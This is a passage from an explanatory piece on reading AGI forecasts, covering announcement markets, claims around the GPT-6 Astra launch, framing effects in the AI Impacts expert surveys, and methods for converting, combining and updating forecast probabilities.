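Other questions depend on what an AI company says. People have bet on whether OpenAI will announce by a particular date that it has reached AGI. In late October 2025, forecasters gave a 1% chance that a major AI lab would claim to have developed AGI during 2025. That question was linked from the page for Metaculus' easier question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020).

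An announcement is easy to observe, so such questions are usually simpler to settle than questions about AGI itself. The difficulty is that a company may have reasons to announce AGI early, such as attracting investors, or to keep quiet, such as avoiding regulation. To get from the chance of an announcement to the chance of AGI, a reader needs two further estimates. Let p be the chance that AGI exists by the deadline, a the chance of an announcement if it does, and b the chance of an announcement if it doesn't. Then

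P(announcement) = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Suppose a market gives a 30% chance that a company will announce AGI by the end of 2028, and that a is 60%. The implied chance of AGI then depends heavily on how likely a false announcement is:

| Chance of an announcement without AGI (b) | Implied chance of AGI (p) |
|---|---|
| 5% | (0.30 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 45% |
| 15% | (0.30 − 0.15) ÷ (0.60 − 0.15) = 33% |
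| 25% | (0.30 − 0.25) ÷ (0.60 − 0.25) = 14% |

The same market price could mean that AGI is almost as likely as not or that it is fairly unlikely, depending on how trustworthy the company's announcement would be. A reader who has no idea how trustworthy it would be can't learn much about AGI from the price.

A contract can give companies a financial stake in whether AGI is declared. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI reached in October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology, and its share of OpenAI's revenue, depended on the panel's verdict. The two companies therefore had opposing financial interests in the outcome, which is a good reason to have outsiders verify the claim.

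This procedure has two steps, and a forecast has to be clear about which one it covers. If there is a 40% chance that OpenAI declares AGI by some date, and a 50% chance that the panel then confirms it in time, the chance of a verified declaration is 20%. The panel can't start the process, so if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it, the panel would have nothing to verify.

### No rule at all

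The *State of AI Report 2026* doesn't define its prediction, "AGI 2027", or name a judge for it. Nathan Benaich graded his own earlier predictions, so he will presumably grade this one too. This resembles the question about Bostrom, except that Bostrom was not to judge his own forecast.

His scale also allows a prediction to be "partly right". Suppose that by late 2027 an AI system does most office work well but makes serious mistakes in medicine and law. One reader could call the prediction right, another partly right and a third wrong, even if they all agreed on what the system can do.

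Even the deadline is unclear. The report's predictions cover the twelve months from October 2026, but "2027" suggests the calendar year. If AGI appeared in November 2027, the prediction would be wrong on the first reading and right on the second.

### What the claims about GPT-6 Astra settled

In September 2026 prominent people in the industry said that AGI had arrived, so we can see how these rules work in practice. OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. At the launch briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on this period, and perhaps this model, as the time when AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that he ended with "Welcome to the AGI era". When reporters pressed him, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept"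 and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified, but added that he personally thought it did.

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts that Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who proposed the cooking test, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or how much evidence would be enough.

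| Question | What would settle it | Effect of the two men's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A demonstration, a developer's statement about the four tests, or a ruling | None; neither man said that Astra met the tests |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | The same, with the harder tests | None, for the same reason |
| LEAP, wave 8 | Agreement by more than half of the panel | None, unless they persuade panelists |
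| XPT | Bostrom's affirmation | None, unless they persuade Bostrom |
| Metaculus, a major lab claims AGI in 2025 | A lab's claim during 2025 | None; they came too late |
| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, on its 2025 terms | OpenAI's declaration, verified by experts | None; OpenAI made no formal declaration |
| "AGI 2027" | Unknown | Probably none; Benaich published it a month later |

Brockman's position at OpenAI matters for the two Metaculus questions about AI systems, because a developer's statement can settle them. But the developer has to say that the system can meet the criteria, such as assembling the Ferrari, and saying "we have AGI" doesn't do that. Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" after the claims about Astra, so he presumably didn't think that Astra was already AGI.

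The hardest case would be a market on whether OpenAI will claim AGI during 2026. Live Science reported that OpenAI representatives had claimed the start of the AGI era, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the company had made no formal claim in its launch materials. A market that accepts any public claim by a senior executive could reasonably resolve YES, whereas one that requires an official company announcement should not. Two such markets could have very similar titles, and a reader who saw only the prices might mistake the difference in price for a disagreement about AI.

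A separate difficulty is that the same model can pass or fail a test depending on how somebody runs it. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark in which an AI has to work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its internal reasoning between requests.

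A forecasting question on when an AI would first score 90% would have resolved that day under one setup and stayed open under the other. Either setup would be defensible, since the standard software makes it easier to compare companies' models and the other setup is closer to how a customer might use Astra. The question's author would have to choose one in advance. Neither result would show that Astra is AGI, as ARC Prize itself cautioned, because the benchmark's closed environments are much simpler than the real world.

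Which system produced the evidence also matters. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open problem about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society notes that a more capable internal model generated the proof and that Astra helped to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it can't count towards Astra under a rule that requires a single system. That requirement is also a problem for Mollick's three models.

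Expert judges might not have agreed either. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten tasks, and would treat success at eight or more as strong evidence that an AI is general. Forrester, a research firm, accepts that AGI has arrived in a barely competent form, but objects that several of those tasks are closer to superintelligence. It also says that Marcus helped to develop *A Definition of AGI*, the definition with ten cognitive domains, but used the ten tasks instead when he answered Huang. If so, a forecaster who used the published definition to predict Marcus' verdict would have relied on the wrong criteria.

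## Checking how the question was worded

Two people forecasting the same event under the same resolution criteria can give different dates because they were asked in different words. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The best evidence of framing effects in AGI forecasts comes from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, in which randomly chosen groups answered differently worded questions. In the 2023 survey, two questions that mean nearly the same thing produced dates 69 years apart.

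### The survey

AI Impacts has run its expert survey on AI progress four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of the 2023 questions are identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 rounds.

For the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and found 18,459 working email addresses. The invitations described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views about the future of AI would not be especially likely to reply. They offered $50 or an equivalent donation to charity. In October 2023, 2,778 people (15%) responded. The researchers looked for signs that respondents held unusual opinions and found nothing that would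 change the results much.

To keep the survey short, each person received a random selection of the questions. One group forecast when machines would be able to do every task (1,714 usable answers), and another forecast when machines would be able to do every occupation (774). Because the questions were assigned at random, the two groups should have held similar views, so a large difference between their answers must come from the questions.

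### Every task or every occupation

The first question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The second was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation is fully automatable when somebody could build machines to do it, unaided, "better and more cheaply than human workers".

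AI Impacts told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Both dates therefore refer to the existence stage.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

Respondents may not have given any of these years themselves. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average chance of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047.

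The order of the two dates is even stranger than the distance between them. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. FAOL should then arrive no later than HLMI, and for any year t

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t).

The researchers' answers break this rule by decades. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (October 2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they "do not know what accounts for this gap".

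### Asking for a year or for a probability

The survey contained a second experiment. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to each of two forms, which they kept throughout:

- in the year form, respondents saw the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90%, and wrote how many years it would take to reach each one;
- in the probability form, they saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and wrote the chance that the event would happen within each one.

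Both forms ask for points on the same cumulative probability curve, so people with a settled view should describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, lists the median answers, before any curve-fitting:

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| **Year form** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
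| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| **Probability form** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

The median answer for HLMI was a 50% chance within 20 years (by 2043) in the year form and within 40 years (by 2063) in the probability form. For FAOL, it was a 50% chance within 70 years (by 2093) in the year form, but only a 10% chance within 50 years (by 2073) in the probability form. AI Impacts didn't ask the probability-form group about any later date, so we don't know when its median would have reached 50%. The forms are closer on when FAOL reaches a 10% chance, with a median of 40 years in the year form and 50 in the probability form.

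The longest period was 40 years for HLMI but 50 for FAOL because of a mistake in an early round. AI Impacts kept the difference so that later rounds would be comparable. In the probability form, the two events can therefore be compared directly only at 10 and 20 years.

The fitted curves show the same doubling. Grace and colleagues report a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years (2040) in the year form and after 34 years (2057) in the probability form. They weighted the two forms equally to get 2047. A survey using only one form would have published a date seven years earlier or ten years later, even with the same definition and the same kind of respondents.

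Other questions show the effect too. AI Impacts asked when machines could do the job of a retail salesperson. The median answer in the probability form was a 50% chance by 2043, but in the year form, about 85% of respondents gave 2043 or an earlier year for the 50% chance.

Grace and colleagues don't know which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, or whether either gives accurate ones. The answers may differ because asking for a year seems to imply that the event will happen, whereas a person who doubts it can easily write 0% next to a date. This is a guess, and the survey can't test it.

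### Testing the explanations for the 69-year gap

The gap between tasks and occupations appears in both forms of answer. In the year form, the median answer is 20 years for tasks and 70 years for occupations. In the probability form, the chance within 20 years is 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. The form of the answer therefore can't be the cause of the gap, and random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups held different views to begin with.

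That leaves the questions, which differed in three ways. The HLMI question was about tasks, while the FAOL question was about occupations. The FAOL group first considered several specific jobs. Only the HLMI group had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption".

**The instruction about disruption.** This makes HLMI a conditional forecast, while FAOL respondents were free to allow for a war or a collapse of research funding. Some arithmetic shows how much disruption they would have had to expect. Suppose that FAOL is exactly as hard as HLMI, and let d be the chance of a major disruption within 20 years. Even if AI progress ended completely after a disruption,

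P(FAOL within 20 years) ≥ (1 − d) × P(HLMI within 20 years, without disruption).

With the median answers, 2% ≥ (1 − d) × 30%, so d is at least 93%. Few researchers can have believed that a disaster on that scale was almost certain, and the median answer in the year form gave FAOL a 90% chance within a century. The 93% figure is only rough, because medians from different groups don't combine exactly like one person's probabilities, but it is far too high for the instruction to explain most of the gap.

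Before the question about full automation, the FAOL group estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and estimate when that would happen. Picturing such a job may have made full automation harder for them to imagine than it was for the HLMI group, whose question referred only to "every task".

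The survey's questions about single tasks give this explanation some support. On average, respondents put a 50% chance of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away. Yet they put HLMI, which covers every task, only 24 years away. These answers don't strictly conflict, because a machine could be better than human mathematicians and still fail at a problem that has defeated all of them. But they are what we would expect if people give later dates when they have a hard example in mind. (OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, announced less than three years after the survey, concerns one of the Millennium Prize problems.)

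**Tasks and occupations.** Respondents may think that an occupation involves more than the tasks in it. Grace and colleagues suggest that some of them pictured physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Respondents also named jobs likely to be among the last to be automated, and their answers cast some doubt on this explanation. The most common category was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Most of this work isn't manual, though AI researchers may have named the jobs they know best.

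Grace and colleagues also suggest that some respondents overlooked the instruction about feasibility and imagined employers actually replacing everyone. Similarly, the blogger thezvi argues in *AI Impacts Survey* that if respondents expected people to bar AI from at least one job, that alone could explain the difference. On this reading, a permanent ban on AI judges would rule out "full automation". He would like to see clarifying questions.

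The data can't separate these explanations any further, because the three differences always came together. Everyone in the FAOL group read about occupations, considered the list of jobs and didn't get the instruction, while everyone in the HLMI group read about tasks, had no list and got the instruction. To measure each effect separately, AI Impacts would need to test all eight combinations. Dividing the 2,488 people who answered one question or the other evenly among them would have put about 311 in each group.

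### The results since 2016

AI Impacts published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026, 21 months after the researchers had answered. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2042 and of full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2098. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its sample.

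| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap | FAOL's distance as a multiple of HLMI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 122 ÷ 45 = 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 142 ÷ 38 = 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 93 ÷ 24 = 3.9 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 74 ÷ 18 = 4.1 |

(Other publications give slightly different figures for the early rounds. AI Impacts first reported 2059 for HLMI in 2022 and later revised it, and the journal version of the 2023 study gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016.)

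Researchers still put FAOL about four times as far away as HLMI. The gap between the two dates has almost halved since 2022, but both dates have also come closer, so the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that the framing effect is wearing off. The team that ran the survey still can't explain the difference, Portfolio reports.

Even the direction of change can depend on the question. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for FAOL moved 26 years later. The same surveys could therefore be reported as showing that researchers had hardly changed their minds or that they had become much more sceptical. Only 97 people answered the FAOL question in 2016 and 202 in 2022, so some of the change in that date may be due to chance. Since 2022, both dates have moved earlier in each round.

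The delay in publication makes the latest figures easy to misread. They appeared in the same month as GPT-6 Astra, but the researchers had answered the questions before OpenAI released GPT-5.

### How retelling loses the wording

The abbreviation HLMI can mislead because it has two meanings. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, it meant a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts uses it to mean a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A chart that joined the two surveys in a single "HLMI" line would show researchers' forecasts for one milestone followed by their forecasts for a much harder one.

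Careful publications also change the wording. Sarma and colleagues write in their RAND report that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. RAND's description makes the 69-year gap look like a forecast of how long AI will take to spread through the economy once it can do everything. A government might conclude that it has two generations to prepare its labour market, although AI Impacts didn't ask respondents about that delay. Some respondents may have misread the question in the same way, but nobody knows how many.

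The RAND report warns that framing can move estimates for a single definition by 10 to 15 years. For HLMI in 2023, the difference between the two forms of the question was slightly larger, at 17 years.

News reports can change a question's meaning by changing a word or two. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* describes FAOL as the point at which "an occupation" becomes fully automatable. The survey question covered all occupations, and the first could become automatable decades before the last. The article reports both the question about tasks and the one about occupations, but its headline mentions only tasks.

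Many academic papers leave out the later date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles from the first two pages of Google Scholar results for work citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that reported a date for HLMI or FAOL, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that a reader who knows the survey only through other people's papers will probably have seen 2047 and not 2116.

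The record of the forecast should include the exact question, which is in the questionnaire AI Impacts has published. It should also include the answer format and any earlier instructions or questions, since these may have influenced respondents too.

### Do researchers have a stable view?

One response to these results is that there is no expert opinion on the date to report. Adamczewski mentions that "purists" might call expert opinion undefined or unstable instead of saying that experts disagree. Grace and colleagues count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of their forecasts. They argue that if a seemingly unimportant change in a question changes the answer a lot, even the average answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. They cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates estimated existential risks from AI. The graduates' answers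 differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when they first saw example odds for other unlikely events.

The opposite response is to average across the wordings. Grace and colleagues already combine the year form with the probability form. They note that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even when most of the predictions are not. Adamczewski would also combine the answers about tasks with those about occupations, in a curve that reaches 50% in 2073. He argues that anyone who objects to this should, to be consistent, also want separate results for the year and probability forms. He also thinks two headline dates make it easier for readers to choose the one that suits them.

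Averaging works well when errors fall on both sides of the truth and cancel out. Differences between individuals plausibly do this, but a framing effect pushes a whole group in the same direction, so adding more people doesn't remove it. Averaging across wordings helps only if their effects balance, and the result depends on which wordings the survey included. The midpoint of 2047 and 2116 is about 2082. If AI Impacts had added another question about tasks, and it had also produced 2047, the average of the three would be 2070, about 12 years earlier, even though the researchers' beliefs would be the same. A combined date is a reasonable summary of the answers, but weak evidence that researchers hold a settled view near that date.

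Changes over time still seem to be informative when the wording stays the same. In 2023, even the form of the question that produces later dates gave a forecast of 34 years until HLMI, shorter than the 37 years in the combined forecast from the year before. Differences between groups can also be informative when everyone answers the same question. For example, respondents who had studied for their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

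Answers to another set of questions give some support to the HLMI date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continues at the same pace, the median answer implies human-level performance in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. But HLMI requires human-level performance in every area, including the slowest, so the 19-year and 24-year figures should differ even if researchers are perfectly consistent.

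Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so we can't tell from the survey how someone who answered "20 years" for every task would have answered about every occupation. AI Impacts could put both questions to the same people, point out that jobs consist of tasks, and let them revise their answers. If most of them then gave similar dates for the two events, those dates would be better evidence of what researchers believe than 2047, 2116 or any average. If they still kept the dates far apart, their reasons might explain the gap. Until that is done, anyone who cites the survey should give both dates, each with the question that produced it.

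## Converting the figures to one form

Two forecasts of the same event can give different kinds of number, even when the forecasters were asked the same question. One may be a median year that assumes AGI will arrive, and the other a most likely year or the probability of AGI by 2040. The most useful common form is the unconditional cumulative probability F(t) that the event happens by year t, updated to the present, because it exists even for forecasts that have no median year.

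Converting a forecast changes how it is expressed, but not the event it predicts. Most conversions also need an assumption, which belongs in the record next to the result.

### Removing the condition that AGI arrives

The panel's median of 2050 assumes that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Let q be the chance that they do, and G(t) the chance that they do so by year t if they do at all. For any year before 2100,

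F(t) = q × G(t).

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median answer of 80% for q. It also gives the years in which G reaches 25%, 50% and 75%.

| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the panel agrees before 2100 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Without the condition | 0.8 × 25% = 20% | 0.8 × 50% = 40% | 0.8 × 75% = 60% |

The unconditional median therefore falls between 2050 and 2065. Assuming that the probability rises in a straight line between those years (linear interpolation), it is

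2050 + (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40) × 15 = 2057.5,

or about seven years later than the headline figure. The size of the correction depends on q. If the experts had been 95% sure of agreement before 2100, the median would have moved by less than two years. If they had given it less than 50%, there would be no median before 2100 at all.

Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional chance by 2047 is 40%. The institute's announcement has no quartiles for them, so a reader has no second point for interpolating their unconditional median.

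For a single forecaster the multiplication is exact. For a panel it is only approximate, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Consider a panel of three:

| | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if before 2100 | Unconditional chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Femi | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| Gita | 100% | 90% | 90% |
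| Median | 80% | 50% | 20% |

Multiplying the first two medians gives 40%, twice the true median of 20%. With other answers, the shortcut could give a result that is too low. It is exact if the panelists rank in the same order on both questions, so that whoever is surest of AGI also expects it soonest. Many forecasters probably think that way, which makes 2057 a reasonable estimate. To check it, the institute would have to multiply each panelist's answers and then take the median.

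### Most likely year, median and mean

The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. It can be well before the median. A hypothetical forecaster, Hugo, spreads his probability like this:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 8% | 53% |
| 2031–2040 | 25% | 78% |
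| 2041–2060 | 12% | 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

Hugo's most likely year for AGI is 2027 and his median is 2030. He thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive in 2027.

The best-known case of this confusion is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. Many readers took the title as a confident prediction. In November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer". *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives the AGI medians of two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland.

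| | Median in April 2025 | Median in January 2026 | Change in median | Apparent change, starting from "2027" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years | 7.5 years |

(The calculation treats a bare year as the middle of that year, as the project does in its own graph.)

Both authors had come to think an early date less likely, but their views had changed less than the last column suggests. The project complains that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Washington Post* compared the old most likely year with newer figures based on medians. The same newspapers presented a result calculated with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view. The project accepts some of the blame because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new most likely years very prominently.

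A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog mixed up modes and medians. One table listed the most likely years for AGI (2029 for Kokotajlo and 2028 for Lifland) near the medians for a "superhuman coder" (2030 and 2033). The reader asked why the forecasters expected AGI before an AI that could only program. A reply under the post explained that they didn't, because the AGI row listed modes and the coder row listed medians.

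No standard correction turns a most likely year into a median. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was one year after the scenario's date, and Lifland's was four years after it. If a forecaster gives only a most likely year, it is better to look for a median she gave at about the same time than to add a few years. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that the scenario described what he and his coauthors thought was most likely, and that one could debate whether this meant the median or the mode. Even the most likely outcome can be quite unlikely when there are many alternatives. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story.

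To calculate a mean, Hugo would multiply each year by its probability and add up the results, but he has no year to enter for "never". His mean is 2130 if he enters the year 3000, and 2830 if he enters 10,000. Any chance that AGI never arrives, however small, leaves the mean undefined. Koby Lewis argues for medians on this basis in a post that PulseAugur's *AI experts clarify AGI timeline definitions, favoring median over mean* summarises. Lewis also observes that people who talk about a "two-year timeline" often don't say which kind of figure they are using. Hugo could still give a mean of about 2033, but only on the condition that AGI arrives.

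### From a median to the chance by a given year

A median gives the value of F at only one date. At any earlier date, F could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, so Ana and Ben could share a median of 2040 but give 10% and 35% for 2030.

A second point narrows this down. Because F never falls, its value in any year between two known points must lie between their probabilities. A straight line gives an estimate within those limits:

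F(t) ≈ F(a) + (t − a) ÷ (b − a) × (F(b) − F(a)).

The expert panel's chance for 2045 lies between 20% (the 2039 figure) and 40% (the 2050 figure), and the estimate is 20 + 6 ÷ 11 × 20 = 31%. The year 2030 comes before the panel's earliest figure, so without a further assumption we can say only that the chance for 2030 is at most 20%.

Straight lines are much less reliable beyond the last known point. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A straight line through the first two points would reach 100% in 2090, but his figure for 2100 shows that he expected the curve to flatten out long before that.

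With a single point, everything depends on the assumed shape. The simplest assumption is that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year if it hasn't arrived already. If a forecaster gives a probability p for the next n years, her median is then

n × ln(0.5) ÷ ln(1 − p)

years away. Lifland faced this problem when he reconstructed the history of his and Kokotajlo's forecasts for the AI Futures Project, because some of the old records held just one probability.

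| Forecast | Probability on record | Median if the yearly chance is constant | Median in Lifland's history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2018 | 30% by 2040 | 2061 | 2070, a guess |
| Kokotajlo, early 2020 | 40% by 2040 | 2047 | 2050, a guess |
| Lifland, July 2022 | 20% by 2036 | 2065 | 2050, stated at the time |

The method's results are close to the guesses for early 2020, when the known probability was already near 50%, but differ from them by nine years for 2018. Lifland's own forecast is a better test of the method because he stated both points. Assuming a constant yearly chance would have put his median 15 years too late, so he evidently thought the chance would rise after 2036.

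"By 2027" can also mean either by the start of the year or by its end, which matters when the probability rises quickly. Linear interpolation between the quartiles of Metaculus' August 2025 forecast for weakly general AI gives a 44% chance by the start of 2027 and a 56% chance by the end, so a reader who assumes the wrong meaning could be off by 12 percentage points.

Some well-known forecasts give a date without a clear probability, so they don't supply even one point on a distribution. Anthropic has predicted extremely capable AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that it is unclear how likely the company thinks this is. Some of the company's statements, such as those with "we expect", suggest a probability above 50%, and others don't. Entering early 2027 as Anthropic's median would therefore be a guess.

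### Combining many forecasters into one figure

A survey can combine its answers by taking the mean or median of either the probabilities people give for a certain year or the years in which their forecasts reach a certain probability.

The mean of the years is useless in practice because a few enormous answers determine it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, according to Adamczewski, while the median was 70. The median of the years does not have this problem, and it produces the same curve as the median of the probabilities.

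That leaves the mean or the median of the probabilities. They can be far apart, as with these five invented forecasters:

| | Five answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by an early year | 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 90% | 20% | 2% |
| Chance by a late year | 10%, 90%, 95%, 99%, 100% | 79% | 95% |

One optimist raises the mean in the early year, and one sceptic lowers it in the late year. Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he plotted, with the median starting below the mean and ending above it. He also found that many researchers gave full automation by 2080 or 2100 a probability near zero and many gave it one near 100%, so a combined figure of, say, 40% would describe hardly anyone's view.

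Statisticians have proposed other averages, including the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, but the figure from the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply this method to the survey, because a single answer of 0% can force the combined figure to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%.

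The type of curve that analysts fit to each person's answers could also matter. Grace and colleagues used gamma distributions, which have two adjustable parameters and so usually can't match all three of a person's answers exactly. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that pass through all three answers, took the median instead of the mean, and combined the question about every task (HLMI) with the one about every occupation.

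| | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation for occupations gives 2110 where the published paper has 2116.)

The flexible curves corrected some bad individual fits but made almost no difference to these results. For each question on its own, Adamczewski's method gives a median year very similar to the published one, so most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from combining the two questions.

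Taking the median affected the ends of the curve most. The combined forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either question did with the original method. Combining the questions can't have caused that, since an equal mix of the two original curves would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843. The 80% date therefore depends on using the median, but Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it works equally well for years and for probabilities.

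He is much surer that surveys should show how far their respondents disagree. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048, and from 25% to 100% for automation by 2103. If there is room for only one sentence, he would give the 20% and 80% dates and leave out the median.

When comparing two groups, it matters most that their forecasts are combined in the same way. The expert panel's published figures are medians across panelists, while the AI Impacts curves are means, so some of the difference between them, especially for early dates, may come from how the forecasts were combined. Adamczewski has released his code with the survey data, so anyone can recalculate the survey's curves as medians.

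### Forecasts made at different times

An old forecast includes some probability for years that have since passed. If the event hasn't happened by year s, the forecaster's chance for a later year t becomes

(F(t) − F(s)) ÷ (1 − F(s)).

The 2023 survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without it, the chance by 2047 becomes

(0.50 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 44%.

In late 2026 less than 10% of the probability has expired, so the corrected figure is between 44% and 50%.

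If the forecast is also conditional, it is important to remove the condition before correcting for the years without AGI. If the panel hasn't agreed by the end of 2039 that AGI exists, its unconditional chance for 2050 falls from 40% to (0.40 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 = 25%. Correcting the conditional figures first would give (0.50 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 33%, and multiplying by 80% would then give 27%. This is too high because the chance of agreement before 2100 would also have fallen, from 80% to 75%.

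The correction accounts only for the fact that the event hasn't happened yet. It can therefore only make AGI look less likely by a given date, but forecasters also respond to news. Between the last two AI Impacts surveys, researchers' median for HLMI moved five years earlier, while the formula alone would have moved it later.

Used carefully, the formula can help show how forecasters responded to news. Metaculus' median for weakly general AI moved from April 2027 to June 2028 between August 2025 and June 2026, which looks like a loss of confidence. But the August forecast had put about 34% of its probability on dates before 20 June 2026. Removing that share moves the median to the date when the original curve reached

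34% + 0.5 × 66% = 67%,

which is around May 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was almost a year earlier than that. Users had apparently become more optimistic about AI progress, even though their date had moved back by 14 months. This is a rough result, since it depends on straight lines between the quartiles, and some of the people making forecasts had probably changed.

How much a year without AGI should count depends on the model behind the forecast. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains that the semi-informative priors model generalises Laplace's rule of succession. The original rule puts the chance of success after n failures at 1 ÷ (n + 2), which is 8.3% after 10 failed years and 1.4% after 70. The result therefore depends on when the count begins. Somebody who thinks research before the 2010s had no chance of producing AGI should not count those years as failures.

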